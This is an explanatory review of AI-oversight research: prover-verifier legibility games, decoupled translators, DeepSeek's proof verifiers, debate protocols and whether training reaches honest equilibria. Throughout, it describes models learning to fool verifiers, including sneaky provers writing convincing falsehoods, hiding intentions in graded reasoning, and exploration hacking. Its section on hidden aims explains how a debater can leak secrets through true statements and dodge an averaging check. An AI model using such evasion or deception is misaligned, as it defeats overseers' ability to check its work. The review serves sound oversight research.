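Training against the smallest verifier produced some strange solutions. Asked for the age of a girl's father, the prover wrote sentence after sentence about introducing "useful notations" and then answered in dollars. A verifier this weak may be unable to check anything, so the prover learns only which phrases earn a high score. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier as large as the prover fails because a sneaky prover that closely resembles the verifier can predict its mistakes.

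This would mean that the method works only when the gap in ability is neither too small nor too large. But the researchers tuned the mixture of old and new solutions only for the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, then used the same mixture for the others. With better settings, the method might also work with the smallest and largest verifiers. The table also doesn't show how large a gap would be workable between a person and a much more capable model, since nobody can place a person on a scale of pretraining compute.

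To test soundness, the researchers trained new provers only to fool a finished verifier. They used three different rewards, including one based solely on the verifier's score. After the first round of training, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4. The verifiers became harder to fool, which is useful but falls short of soundness, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are far from complete.

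### What people could check

In the main human study, the researchers assigned solutions from several stages of training to 75 contractors and collected 15,983 judgments. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage and worked for at most four hours. The researchers removed four contractors whose answers were no better than guessing.

The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions during training. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the starting model's, and the prover was much more accurate. This is good evidence that legibility to a small model can carry over to people, at least on easy problems. But the study left out problems on which all 128 sampled solutions were correct or all were incorrect, about a third of the problems in each round. The researchers also asked contractors to judge the whole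 solution but counted it as correct if its final answer was right, so a contractor who rejected a right answer because of a faulty step would presumably have counted as mistaken.

The evidence for sneaky solutions is much weaker. The paper's abstract reports that people became less accurate at judging them as training progressed, which would suggest that whatever fools the small verifier also fools people. But this result comes from an earlier pilot study with ten contractors and a one-minute limit, which Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. The contractors judged the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline even if the solutions hadn't changed, though practice would tend to raise accuracy.

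Independently of the pilot, the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate small portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the lowest rating within each solution stayed very low. This fits with solutions that are mostly sound but contain one clear error. It also means that GPT-4 could still find the error, even though it was subtle for a hurried person.

The pilot also supplied the human judgments for the equal-sized verifier and for provers without roles, which the researchers rewarded only for the verifier's score. Training without roles made the verifier somewhat more robust, but people became no better at judging the provers' solutions. If the pilot can be trusted here, training against a verifier isn't enough to make solutions legible, and the two roles matter. A new study that shows contractors the rounds in random order would settle this cheaply.

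### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the prover trained only for correct answers, a difference called the *legibility tax*. OpenAI reports that the game achieved half of the accuracy gain from correctness-only training. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60 per cent for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the correctness-only prover. These figures imply that the starting model's accuracy was roughly 40 per cent.

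A developer may well decide that readable solutions aren't worth losing 20 percentage points of accuracy. But the loss may be smaller than it looks. The model in this experiment had to solve the problem and explain the solution in the same text, which Kirchner and colleagues think probably limited its accuracy. They suggest letting one model solve the problem without having to be readable, and training a second to turn the result into something people can check. The comparison also depends on when training stops, because the prover trained only for correctness was more legible earlier on. The researchers know of no principled way to choose when to stop.

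Kim and Lee, at the Korean university KAIST, tried the two-model approach in February 2026. Their *decoupled* game has four parts:

1. A *solver* trains for correct answers alone, and the researchers then freeze it.
2. A *faithful translator* rewrites the solver's solution in a checkable form and must keep its final answer, right or wrong.
3. A *sneaky translator* sees the true answer and writes a convincing argument for a different one.
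4. A verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

The 2024 definition of completeness requires the helpful prover to solve every problem, so a model that makes one mistake can't be perfectly checkable. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translator's solution whenever its answer is correct. They argue that a realistic model will get some problems wrong while giving checkable proofs for others. They prove that, with the verifier leading, their game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and the checks are complete and sound. As in the 2024 theorem, the proof relies on a perfect verifier existing.

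They tested the game with much smaller and older models than OpenAI's, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters as solver and translator and a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion as verifier. On 1,024 grade-school problems, the accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as in 2024 | 22.3% |

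Using the translator meant about one fewer correct answer in 1,024 problems, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. However, the design nearly guarantees this result, because the translator is meant to keep the solver's answer, and it did so 99.8 per cent of the time. A translator that copied the solver's text word for word would have matched the solver's accuracy without making anything easier to check.

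The important question is therefore whether the translations are more legible, but Kim and Lee ran no tests with people. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and better structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. These observations are encouraging, but they are much weaker evidence than the thousands of human judgments in the 2024 study. The comparison with the single prover is also doubtful, because that prover may have been a weak version of the original method. It achieved only about 27 per cent of the solver's gain, compared with about half in OpenAI's experiment. Kim and Lee mention that it could not reason before writing its proof, which could be another cause of the tax.

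A further difficulty is that the solver was wrong on 43 per cent of the test problems, where a faithful translator has to argue for a false answer. In the theorem, the translator still earns more for convincing the verifier on these problems, so the faithful and sneaky translators are both rewarded for making a wrong answer persuasive. In their training runs, Kim and Lee instead penalised the faithful translator for persuasive versions of wrong solutions. This seems sensible, but it is another difference between the experiment's reward and the theorem's, and it requires knowing the true answers.

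All of these experiments need true answers during training, which OpenAI's method uses to train the verifier and to reward both roles. Kirchner and colleagues expect the method to be less relevant where true answers are too hard or expensive to collect. They suggest that legibility learned on problems with known answers might carry over to other subjects, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test this. So none of these experiments tests the method on the kind of task scalable oversight is meant for.

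### Should a grader read the reasoning?

In Kirchner and colleagues' method, the verifier scored the model's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning it used to reach an answer. They warned that training pressure on this reasoning might both reduce accuracy and make a model more likely to hide its intentions. Rewarding a model when its reasoning looks good encourages it to write whatever looks good, even if something else is driving its answer.

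This has become a bigger concern since 2024, because developers now read models' reasoning to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, set out early guidelines for reinforcement learning. One of them is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guideline is a recommendation and isn't evidence that every training run complies.

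In 2026 OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had accidentally exposed the reasoning of some of its models to graders during training. Its analyses found no clear loss in how well the reasoning could be monitored, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and noted that Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake. These results are mildly reassuring about small accidents but less informative about legibility training, where a grader would score the reasoning on purpose throughout. OpenAI still expects enough pressure of this kind to make reasoning harder to monitor.

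The 2024 experiment would break the 2026 guideline because its verifier was a grader that read the whole chain of thought. A developer could avoid this in a newer version by showing the verifier only the finished answer, since current reasoning models usually write their reasoning and answer separately. Using a separate translator, as in the decoupled game, would have a similar effect, because the verifier would score the translation and the solver's reward would depend only on whether its answer was right.

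Under either arrangement, a polished solution can show that an answer is correct without revealing how the model found it. Kirchner and colleagues accept this, and distinguish legibility from *explainability*, which concerns the model's actual reasoning. A correct proof is enough for a mathematics problem, wherever it came from, but if an agent may have hidden aims, a developer would also want to see its actual reasoning, which legibility training can't supply.

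The sneaky role is risky because it teaches a model to write convincing falsehoods, and in the 2024 experiment the same weights served both roles. The helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round, possibly for this reason. A developer who planned to release the helpful prover would need to check that it writes convincing falsehoods only when given the sneaky prompt, or use separate models for the two roles.

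### Verifiers that make models better at mathematics

Zhang and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers have mostly used prover-verifier games to make outputs easier for a weaker verifier to check. A similar loop can also make a model more capable. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek used one to train a model to write mathematical proofs. They started from the problem that a correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, which also affects the 2024 experiment. Many proof problems also have no final answer to compare.

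Shao and colleagues' verifier reads a proof, lists its faults, and gives it a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). They first trained it on scores that mathematicians had given to a sample of proofs. But a verifier can match those scores while listing faults that don't exist, so they trained a second checker, the *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the faults are real and justify the score. After the verifier was trained with the meta-verifier, the average quality of its reports, as judged by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate. Because the meta-verifier also supplied the training reward, 0.96 may overstate the reports' quality.

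The proof writer also has to assess its own work. Leaving aside a formatting requirement, its reward is

0.76 × (the proof's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its self-assessment) × (quality of its self-assessment).

Accuracy is 1 minus the difference between the score it gives itself and the verifier's. Suppose the self-assessment is otherwise of perfect quality:

| Verifier's score for the proof | The model admits the faults | The model claims a perfect proof |
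|---|---|---|
| 1 | No faults to admit | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | at most 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

A model gets a higher reward for admitting a fault in its proof than for denying it, and a higher reward still for fixing it. This incentive for honesty depends entirely on the verifier finding the fault. If the verifier misses it and gives the proof full marks, a model that points out the fault gets a lower reward than one that doesn't mention it.

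As the proof writer improved, its proofs became harder to check, and the researchers used them to retrain the verifier. In the last two rounds, they replaced human scores with automatic labels. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier confirmed or rejected the faults it reported. A proof with no confirmed faults counted as correct. Checks showed that these labels agreed well with experts, but an error that the verifier never noticed, perhaps because the argument was obfuscated, would still enter the training data as correct mathematics.

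The resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computing, because for each problem the model began with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and then refined the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the final proofs, so the competition results don't depend on the model's own grading.

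Unlike OpenAI's game, DeepSeek's method has no sneaky role, so nothing trains specifically to find proofs that are wrong but convincing. It is closer to the role-free training that Kirchner and colleagues used for comparison, where the prover is rewarded for the verifier's score and its outputs then help to retrain the verifier. DeepSeek's verifier is also not much weaker than its proof writer, because the proof writer's training starts from the verifier's weights. In OpenAI's experiment, a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that people struggled to follow. DeepSeek could accept proofs that were hard to follow because expert mathematicians read them and its aim was to solve harder problems. Its success shows that a strong verifier can improve a strong model, but not that a weak supervisor can oversee one.

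Shao and colleagues cite neither the 2021 game nor the 2024 one, so DeepSeek's work shows that a laboratory can arrive at a similar loop without building on the game. This is a reason for caution about claiming that OpenAI's legibility experiment led to its later verifiers. The 2024 paper and the accompanying post both describe a trial on one dataset, and the post adds only that OpenAI expected such methods to be instrumental in building verifiable systems. Unless a later OpenAI document names the 2024 experiment as a source, its influence on the company's verifiers remains a guess.

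## Whether training reaches the honest equilibrium

The theorems about these games describe best strategies, but training only changes each model's weights a little at a time, in whatever direction would have raised its recent rewards. The opponent is learning too, so a change that would have helped a moment ago may now make the model play worse.

### Two learners playing matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins a point if the sides match, and the second wins it if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability.

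Suppose both players learn by gradient steps, which are small changes that raise their own payoff. The first player does better with heads whenever the second shows heads more than half the time, so at each update it raises its chance of heads by half the amount by which the second player's chance exceeds 50 per cent. The second player does better when the sides differ, so it lowers its chance of heads by half of the first player's excess over 50 per cent. The table gives the two players' chances of heads, in per cent, for three ways of updating.

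| Updates | Both at once | Taking turns | Looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 and 50.0 | 60.0 and 50.0 | 60.0 and 50.0 |
| 4 | 45.6 and 35.0 | 48.0 and 40.7 | 45.4 and 45.3 |
| 8 | 29.4 and 63.1 | 41.8 and 58.1 | 50.0 and 54.4 |
| 12 | 78.7 and 75.1 | 59.2 and 52.2 | 52.1 and 48.0 |
| 16 | 75.2 and 0 | 50.2 and 39.9 | 48.1 and 50.0 |

When both players update at once, they circle the equilibrium and move about 12 per cent farther from it with each update. By the 16th update, the second player shows only tails. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain that each update is a straight step tangent to the circle the players ought to follow, so it lands slightly outside. Smaller steps slow this drift but don't reverse it.

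When the players take turns, the second responds to the first player's new position, and they keep circling the equilibrium at roughly the same distance. In the last column, each player calculates where its opponent's next ordinary update would lead and responds to that position. This is the extragradient method, one of several that provably reach equilibrium in simple zero-sum games.

The players who take turns never settle on a strategy, but their average strategies converge. Over 1,000 rounds, each player's average chance of heads is within 0.05 percentage points of 50%. *Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) distinguishes this *time-average convergence* from *last-iterate convergence*, in which the strategies themselves settle. Players who update simultaneously also converge on average in games with two strategies each, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*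 over *T* rounds. For players who take turns, *O(1/T) Time-Average Convergence in a Generalization of Multiagent Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves a rate of 1/*T*, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about ten times as many rounds, rather than a hundred times as many.

A developer normally releases the last version of a model, though, and that version could come from a dishonest phase of a cycle that is mostly honest on average. To get the average behaviour, the developer would have to keep old versions and pick one at random for each question, because averaging the networks' weights doesn't average their behaviour. Kirchner and colleagues got some of the benefit with fewer resources by training each new verifier on solutions from all the earlier provers, so that old tricks wouldn't start working again.

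Even the players' average strategies can fail to reach the equilibrium if the game changes during training. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) gives an example where the payoffs grow and shrink on a repeating schedule, and the averages stay away from the equilibrium even though it never moves. Nobody has shown that this happens in debate, but retraining the judge during training also changes the payoffs.

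Another way to avoid the cycle is a leader-follower scheme, in which the first player makes small changes and the second finds its best reply before each one. If the first player shows heads 60 per cent of the time, the second always shows tails, and the first loses 0.2 points per round on average. This loss disappears only at 50 per cent, so small enough steps bring the first player close to 50 per cent. The second player keeps jumping between all heads and all tails, but this matters little if the developer only wants to use the first player. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend this approach for prover-estimator debate, with several updates to the estimator for each update to the prover.

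The players in these examples adjust their probabilities directly, whereas a neural network adjusts weights, which determine its behaviour in a complicated way. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) studies zero-sum games of this second kind, where learning can cycle or stop at a point that isn't an equilibrium. For example, if small changes to a player's weights don't change its chance of playing heads, gradient learning leaves the weights as they are, even if that chance is 90 per cent.

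### Learning with too many possible arguments

A debater who can send a 1,000-bit message, or about 125 characters, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible moves, compared with two in matching pennies. Standard learning algorithms for games are impossibly slow at that size. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask what would make learning feasible.

They measure learning by *regret*, the difference between what a player earned and what it would have earned with the best fixed strategy. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret falls to zero, their average play approaches equilibrium. They give each player an oracle, unrelated to the human-judgment oracle, that finds the best reply to the opponent's entire record in one step. Even this isn't enough, because in the worst case no efficient algorithm can keep regret below about √*N*, where *N* is the number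 of possible moves.

The oracle can solve this problem by adding a random bonus to the value of each move before choosing. Total regret over *T* rounds is then at most about √(*T* ln *N*). With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages, ln *N* is only about 693. If payoffs are between 0 and 1, and ignoring constant factors, average regret falls to 0.1 after about 69,000 rounds and to 0.01 after about seven million. This algorithm dates from 2005 and is enough for a zero-sum debate. The paper's new theorem also controls a second kind of regret, which matters mainly in games that aren't zero-sum.

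The oracle performs the hardest step, which is finding the best reply. In the factoring example, the best reply to an obfuscated argument names the interval that contains a factor, so the oracle would have to factor enormous numbers in one step. A developer would have to replace the oracle with ordinary training against all past opponents, and no theorem guarantees that this training will find the best reply. The result also applies to any zero-sum game with such an oracle, whether or not its equilibria are honest.

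Xinyi Chen and colleagues didn't train any weights in the paper's experiment, so it doesn't test learning in this sense. They prompted GPT-3.5 to debate 100 of the easier QuALITY questions, with another copy as judge. In one version they added noise to the scores the debaters saw, in another they made the debaters' wording more random, and in a third they did both. Only the third gave significantly more correct verdicts than debates with no noise (*p* = 0.045, one-tailed), which is weak evidence because they tested three versions.

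### What the prover's payoff reveals

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose using the prover's average payoff to tell whether training has succeeded. With *ρ* = 4 and depth 3, an honest prover earns 1/256 per debate.

But suppose the estimator has learned to accept everything the prover says. A lying prover gives a false answer, the estimator agrees with complete confidence, and the prover receives the full starting reward. It then calls every later estimate "about right", so it neither wins nor loses any bets. Its payoff is exactly 1/256, the same as for perfect honesty. A developer therefore can't use the payoff to show that training reached the equilibrium. If the developer already knows that it did, they can conclude from a low payoff that the prover didn't have enough sturdy arguments for answers it knew.

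A developer could test the estimator by freezing the prover and training the estimator further. If the prover's payoff falls, the original training stopped too early. Buhl and colleagues suggest this as one possible check for exploration hacking. An unchanged payoff is less informative, because the extra training may get stuck where the first run did.

For neural networks, Xinyi Chen and colleagues assume an oracle that finds best replies, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume a training method that converges. Neither paper proves that gradient training satisfies its assumption. In Guan and Hou's small trial of prover-estimator debate, training didn't produce honest play. The October 2026 protocol avoids cycles by giving Bob a fixed strategy, but Alice could still get stuck before she learns to answer honestly.

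### The reachability objection

In 2026 the founders of Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research, wrote that debate would be "useless" if its equilibria were safe but practical training couldn't reach them. One of them, Irving, helped write the 2018 proposal and both later protocols that limit the honest debater's computing power. The founders hope that learning theory and game theory together can predict which equilibria training will reach.

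The founders note that some reinforcement learning algorithms have convergence guarantees but neural networks don't, and say they don't aim to prove any for neural networks. They plan to prove that alignment methods work under stated assumptions about training, and to use experiments to bring practice as close to those assumptions as possible. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving imagined a simple mathematical model of an AI system with a set of superhuman heuristics, and asked whether anyone could prove that scalable oversight would work on it. He said that "currently you absolutely cannot do that."

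Equilibrium theorems are still useful for rejecting bad protocols, even if training may not reach the equilibrium. Better training at least pushes models toward honesty when honesty is the best strategy in the game, but it will produce better liars when lying is the best strategy. Buhl and colleagues make the related point that exploration helps much less when the reward is wrong.

Defenders could add that self-play produced superhuman Go programs before anyone had proved that such training reaches equilibrium. That is a good reason to keep proving theorems about equilibria, but it doesn't show that training reaches them. Go programmers could test their programs against outside opponents, and nobody has a comparable test of honesty on questions people can't check.

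Buhl and colleagues say a developer would have to show three things. First, an approximate equilibrium must exist between models with realistic computing power, which requires a proof. Second, training must have reached a local equilibrium, which a developer could support by showing that rewards have levelled off and outputs look reasonable. Third, that local equilibrium must also be an approximate global one.

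Buhl and colleagues have little evidence for the third claim. Computers can quickly solve leader-follower games whose strategies fit in a table, but debates between language models are not games of that kind. The researchers suspect that debate may be a particularly slow case, because justifying step by step what a model has learned from many examples might take a huge tree of arguments. They treat exploration hacking as the main danger, a judgment they call "mostly a hunch", and have no good evidence that training won't simply get stuck. They also assume that the model isn't capable enough to manipulate its own training.

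To rule out exploration hacking, they suggest training a second model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring, or sampling many answers from a trusted model to see what the debater should have found. They strongly expect developers will also need new ways to examine a model's internal workings.

### Honest debaters with hidden aims

Even if training reaches an honest equilibrium, the debaters may have other aims. In September 2026, Holland and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, showed that a debater can pursue such an aim without giving a wrong answer or breaking the rules. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and one debater also wants the judge to think that poor maintenance caused the damage. If several pieces of evidence would each show that the bridge is unsafe, that debater can pick one that also hints at poor maintenance.

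Formally, the debater maximises

*Φ* + *λΨ*,

where *Φ* measures success at the task, *Ψ* measures success at the hidden aim, and *λ* is the weight the debater gives to the hidden aim. It considers only strategies that keep its chance of winning above some threshold. When many strategies win about equally often, the hidden aim decides between them.

In the clearest case, a model leaks a secret while making only true statements. Suppose it has to find any one marked entry in a long list, and both halves contain marked entries. It could search mostly in the first half to signal "yes" and mostly in the second half to signal "no". Any answer it gives is correct, so a judge who checks only whether the entry is marked will accept it, but the entry's position hints at the secret.

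The main theorems concern the version of doubly-efficient debate in which the writer states a probability at each step. For the least sensitive tasks (*K* = 1), the judge rejects a probability only if it appears to be off by at least 1/600. Holland and colleagues prove that a debater can shift every probability by any amount under 1/2,400 while keeping its chance of winning within about 1.3 percentage points of the program's true chance of a "yes". The debater can reveal a secret by shifting the probabilities up for "yes" and down for "no".

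This works very slowly. If every step is a fair coin toss and the debater shifts its probabilities by almost the full 1/2,400, the number of heads in a million steps changes by about 417, less than the typical random variation of 500. A reader who knew what total to expect could guess the secret correctly about 80 per cent of the time. After 5.76 million steps, the change is about 2,400 and the random variation 1,200, so the reader would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

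In ordinary language, a well-chosen example can leak a yes-or-no fact in one sentence, whereas few people would worry about a debate that takes millions of steps to do so. Holland and colleagues measure only how much information the transcript contains, so their theorems don't show that a judge would notice the leaked information or be influenced by it.

Their partial remedy lets the critic challenge the average error over the last *W* rounds. With a window of 10,000 rounds, the judge can detect a steady shift 100 times smaller than in a single round. But measuring an average 100 times more precisely takes 10,000 times as many human answers, which raises the number for one dispute from about 20 million to about 200 billion. A debater could also evade the check by shifting odd rounds up and even rounds down for "yes", and the reverse for "no", because the errors would average out to zero.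 The check doesn't help in the list example, where the debater makes no errors.

### From honest answers to a safe system

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. Since nobody can check them directly, they compare debate with an imaginary process in which a judge considers every argument and counterargument. A developer would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that those answers are mostly true.

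The second claim could fail even with perfect debaters. A researcher's sense of which experiments are promising may be right but impossible to defend step by step, so the process could reject it. More seriously, a debater could use a term in two senses, as in the iceberg debates, and prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination to catch this.

Continued training is meant to keep the model honest when its tasks change. Let *L* be the most harm one decision can do, *k* the number of decisions between updates, *ε* the error rate, and *T* the total number of decisions. Compared with a perfectly aligned system, the total loss is at most on the order of

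*Lk*√*T* + *LεT*.

The first term covers the time training takes to catch up, and the second covers the errors debate never catches. With *k* = 10 and an error rate of 1 per cent, each term comes to 10,000*L* after a million decisions, and from then on the second is larger. The argument therefore works only if *L* is small. It also needs a learner that is guaranteed to catch up, which nobody has proved for neural networks either.

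As an extra check on the agent's final research paper, the developers train a separate copy of the model to examine it, hold several debates about it, and use the paper only if it passes them all. If a false paper had an independent one in ten chance of passing each debate, it would have a one in 1,000 chance of passing three. But if the paper exploits a blind spot in the judge, it could pass every time.

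Several assumptions had little or no evidence behind them when the sketch appeared in May 2025:

| Assumption | Support in the sketch |
|---|---|
| Training reaches the honest equilibrium | A result about much simpler games |
| The model doesn't avoid highly rewarded strategies | Ideas for tests |
| Small errors wouldn't change the answers of the full process | None |
| Neither people nor the models that imitate them make serious systematic errors | Proposed trial debates and tests of the judge model |
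| The remaining errors are too few for sabotage | A proposed analysis of possible attacks |

The training experiments since then bear mainly on the first row, and their results are mixed. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, the solver stayed accurate while the critic learned to attack correct work. The sketch expresses hope that prover-estimator debate would avoid obfuscated arguments, but Irving said of these arguments in 2026 that "we don't have a good solution to this problem."

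The work of Holland and colleagues exposes a different weakness in the safety case, which assumes the worst about every error but doesn't count misleading people with true statements as an error. Buhl and colleagues note that a paper could contain true but subtly misleading claims, and that debates about the claims' truth might not catch them. Debating each action the agent takes while preparing the paper should help, and regular resets make it harder to build up a misleading picture over many papers. They say other methods may still be needed against choices that look harmless one at a time but do damage together.

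## Who produced these protocols: game-theory teams or alignment teams

Alignment researchers proposed debate and have run most of the AI laboratories' experiments with it. University researchers invented prover-verifier games, and complexity theorists have written a growing share of the proofs about debate. Eight people wrote the papers behind the debate protocols of 2018, 2023, 2025 and 2026, counting the three who joined the 2025 paper when they corrected it. Only one of them, Georgios Piliouras, has a clear link to a laboratory's game-theory team.

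In the table, "none" means that the paper contains no theorem about the game, or no training of its players.

| Case | Who proposed it | Who proved its properties | Who trained models | Team or university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, 2018 | Irving and colleagues | The same | None (a search program played) | OpenAI's safety team |
| Doubly-efficient debate, 2023 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | The same | None | Google DeepMind |
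| Prover-estimator debate, 2025, corrected 2026 | Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras | The same, with a correction by Chen, Li and Xun | Guan and Hou, in a small trial | Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute; Berkeley and UT Austin for the correction |
| October 2026 debate protocol | Li and colleagues | The same | None | UT Austin, Berkeley and Google DeepMind |
| Debaters trained on hidden stories, 2023–24 | Adapted from the 2018 game | None | Radhakrishnan's project; Arnesen, Rein and Michael | Anthropic; New York University |
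| Debate training on mathematics, 2026 | Adapted from the 2018 game | None | Kenton and colleagues | Google DeepMind |
| Prover-verifier games, 2021 | Anil and colleagues | The same | The same | University of Toronto |
| Neural interactive proofs, 2024 | Hammond and Adam-Day | The same | The same | University of Oxford |
| Legibility training, 2024 | Kirchner and colleagues, adapting the 2021 game | The same | The same | OpenAI's Superalignment Games team |
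| Decoupled game, 2026 | Kim and Lee | The same | The same | KAIST |

An author list doesn't show who had which idea, and for the debate theory, the order of names doesn't help. The prover-estimator paper lists its first three authors alphabetically and does the same for the three who joined later. The October 2026 paper lists Li and Xun in random order.

### OpenAI's safety team and Irving's career

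A forum post announcing the 2018 paper described Irving and colleagues as "the OpenAI safety team". In the comments, Christiano said his main argument for debate dated from 2015. He argued that a debater would seek out errors that amplification might miss. OpenAI opened in December of that year, so part of the idea may be older than the laboratory.

The game theory in the 2018 paper was mostly textbook material: zero-sum rewards, Nash equilibria, and self-play as in the Go programs. The more specialised mathematics came from complexity theory. The safety team could therefore write the proposal without a game theorist, although the proposal relied on results that game theorists established decades earlier.

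Irving worked on both the 2018 proposal and the later theory, and he was working on safety or alignment when he helped write each of his three debate protocols. In *Why I joined AISI*, he describes leading the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind before he moved to the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in April 2024. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, and that very few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy. At the institute, he soon spent most of his time on safety cases for loss of control, the kind of argument that Buhl and colleagues later sketched for debate.

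In 2026 Irving co-founded Resolution with colleagues from the institute's Alignment Team and from Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of learning theory to alignment. The founders want 40 to 80 staff within two years and hope to raise $100 million to $150 million at first. They chose to stay outside the AI laboratories partly because they think safety research there has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. Research directors will report to Irving but have substantial autonomy.

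The founders list game theory as one of their research areas, covering mechanism design and two more abstract topics. They put debate under scalable oversight, which they describe as complexity theory plus experiments. So their organisation doesn't classify debate as game theory, even though it plans to invest in game theory and is led by one of debate's inventors. They look to game theory for help with a different question, whether equilibria can be reached.

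### A games team inside an alignment organisation

The team behind the legibility paper is the strongest candidate for a games team at a lab that worked on oversight. Kirchner and colleagues credit the project in a footnote to "the Superalignment Games team", about which little else is public.

More is known about its parent organisation. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work out how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. The company set a four-year deadline and promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who also co-wrote the legibility paper, led the team.

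Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Within days OpenAI had disbanded the whole Superalignment team, according to a Wired report relayed in TweakTown's *OpenAI disbands team dedicated to mitigating existential risk of AI*. By the time OpenAI announced the legibility results on 17 July, the team that produced them no longer existed. The paper notes that three of its six authors, Harri Edwards, Leike and Yuri Burda, did the work while at OpenAI. In late August Fortune (2024) named Jan Hendrik Kirchner, one of the two lead authors, among safety researchers who had also left. At least four of the six had therefore left by then, about six weeks after the announcement.

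Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, said that other teams were doing some of the dissolved groups' research, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. It is unclear from his remark whether that research included prover-verifier games.

The Superalignment Games team is better classed as an alignment team than as a game-theory team. It took the prover-verifier game from earlier work in Toronto and justified studying it by its promise for overseeing superhuman models. The team borrowed from complexity theory in comparing its set-up to learning a verification protocol for NP. It also proved a theorem about Stackelberg equilibria, but its main contribution was getting the game to work with large language models and testing the results on people.

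### The game theorist on two debate papers

DeepMind's page for doubly-efficient debate lists Brown-Cohen and colleagues without naming a team. However, the lab's alignment researchers Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) present it in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* as part of their team's research on "amplified oversight", their term for scalable oversight. Shah and Farquhar (2026) do the same for prover-estimator debate in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*.

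That team descends partly from Irving's. Google DeepMind says in a hiring post that the team grew out of the Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside directory, lists Jonah Brown-Cohen among the lab's safety researchers. So two of the three people who wrote doubly-efficient debate came from the alignment side.

The third, Piliouras, came from game theory. His homepage advertises jobs at "the Game Theory Team" in DeepMind's London office and lists algorithmic game theory and multi-agent learning first among his interests. He presumably belongs to the team, though he doesn't say so outright. When the first debate paper appeared, he was also an associate professor at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. SCAI's *Georgios Piliouras* (2023), a conference biography from the following month, lists his other fields as blockchain, chaos theory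 and dynamical systems.

The author lists of the two debate papers don't show what he contributed, but his earlier work on what happens when players in a game learn from each other suggests one possibility. AI Singapore's *Understanding the Behaviour of Learning Algorithms in Zero-sum Games* describes his efforts to design learning methods that settle at an equilibrium instead of behaving chaotically. He co-wrote the study of players who take turns in matching pennies with Bailey and Gidel. He also co-wrote the 2019 work on cycles and spurious equilibria.

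Doubly-efficient debate doesn't need this expertise, because honesty is a dominant strategy there and the proof doesn't depend on how anyone learns. Prover-estimator debate is a closer match, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues build the estimator in their proof through repeated play against a fixed prover. A specialist in learning in games could well have contributed to that argument, but complexity theorists also use such constructions, so dividing the credit more precisely would be a guess.

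The evidence about where the question came from is better. In October 2024 Shah and colleagues wrote that the main gap in doubly-efficient debate was the need to write out the whole argument in steps people could judge. They mentioned work in progress that they hoped would close this gap. Prover-estimator debate followed eight months later.

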